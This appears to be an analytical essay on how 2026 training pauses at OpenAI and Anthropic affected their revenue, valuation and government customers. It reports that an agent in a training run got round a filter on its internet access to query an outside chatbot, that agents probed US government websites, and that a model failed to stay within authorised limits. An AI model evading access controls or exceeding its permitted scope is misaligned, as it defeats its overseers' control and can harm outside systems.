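On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by attempting tasks) for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. The pause may have delayed a later model by a couple of weeks, but it had no visible effect on revenue, which reached a record that quarter.

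The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

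OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). It did release GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine office work, in October, and GPT-6.2 later in the autumn. Either the pause on training had ended by then, or OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-6.2 before the pause began.

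OpenAI stopped growing in those months. Its annual revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its own target for the quarter. The target was therefore around $62 billion. If the whole shortfall came from the pause and the shelved release, they were costing the company:

($62 billion − $50 billion) ÷ 12 = $1 billion a month

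The true figure is probably much lower. The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A month later, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Because OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had no new flagship to compete with Opus 5.5 in October. The pause might also have made GPT-6.2 worse by interrupting its training, in which case the pause would be partly to blame, but only people inside OpenAI could know whether it did.

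Investors became less enthusiastic too, though not necessarily because of the pauses. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September. Investors then learned that its revenue was about $20 billion a year lower than reported, and by the end of October it was seeking $1.25 trillion. It also put off its own share sale until 2027. It was still trying to close the funding round in early December, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

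OpenAI stopped training because its models had already escaped its controls, not because it chose to go first, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Some of what it lost by stopping was therefore due to the accidents. A company that kept training after such incidents might have had a worse accident, or the government might have ordered it to stop.

### Whether the pauses reached military customers

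Neither company seems to have said whether its pauses covered government or classified customers. OpenAI's August pause applied to training, so all customers could keep using the models they had. Its September statement also covered inference with tools. Read literally, the statement could have stopped an intelligence analyst from using one of OpenAI's most capable models to search files, but press reports treated it as a pause on OpenAI's own work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but an agency might already have had a copy, because the June executive order lets companies share models with the government before release. It is not known whether any agency did.

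Anthropic's November delay applied to pretraining, and a government version of its next flagship would probably start from the same pretrained model. If so, government users will also have to wait at least six weeks longer for it. But the Pentagon says it no longer uses Anthropic's models for war, and the delay doesn't slow the models that OpenAI and Google supply.
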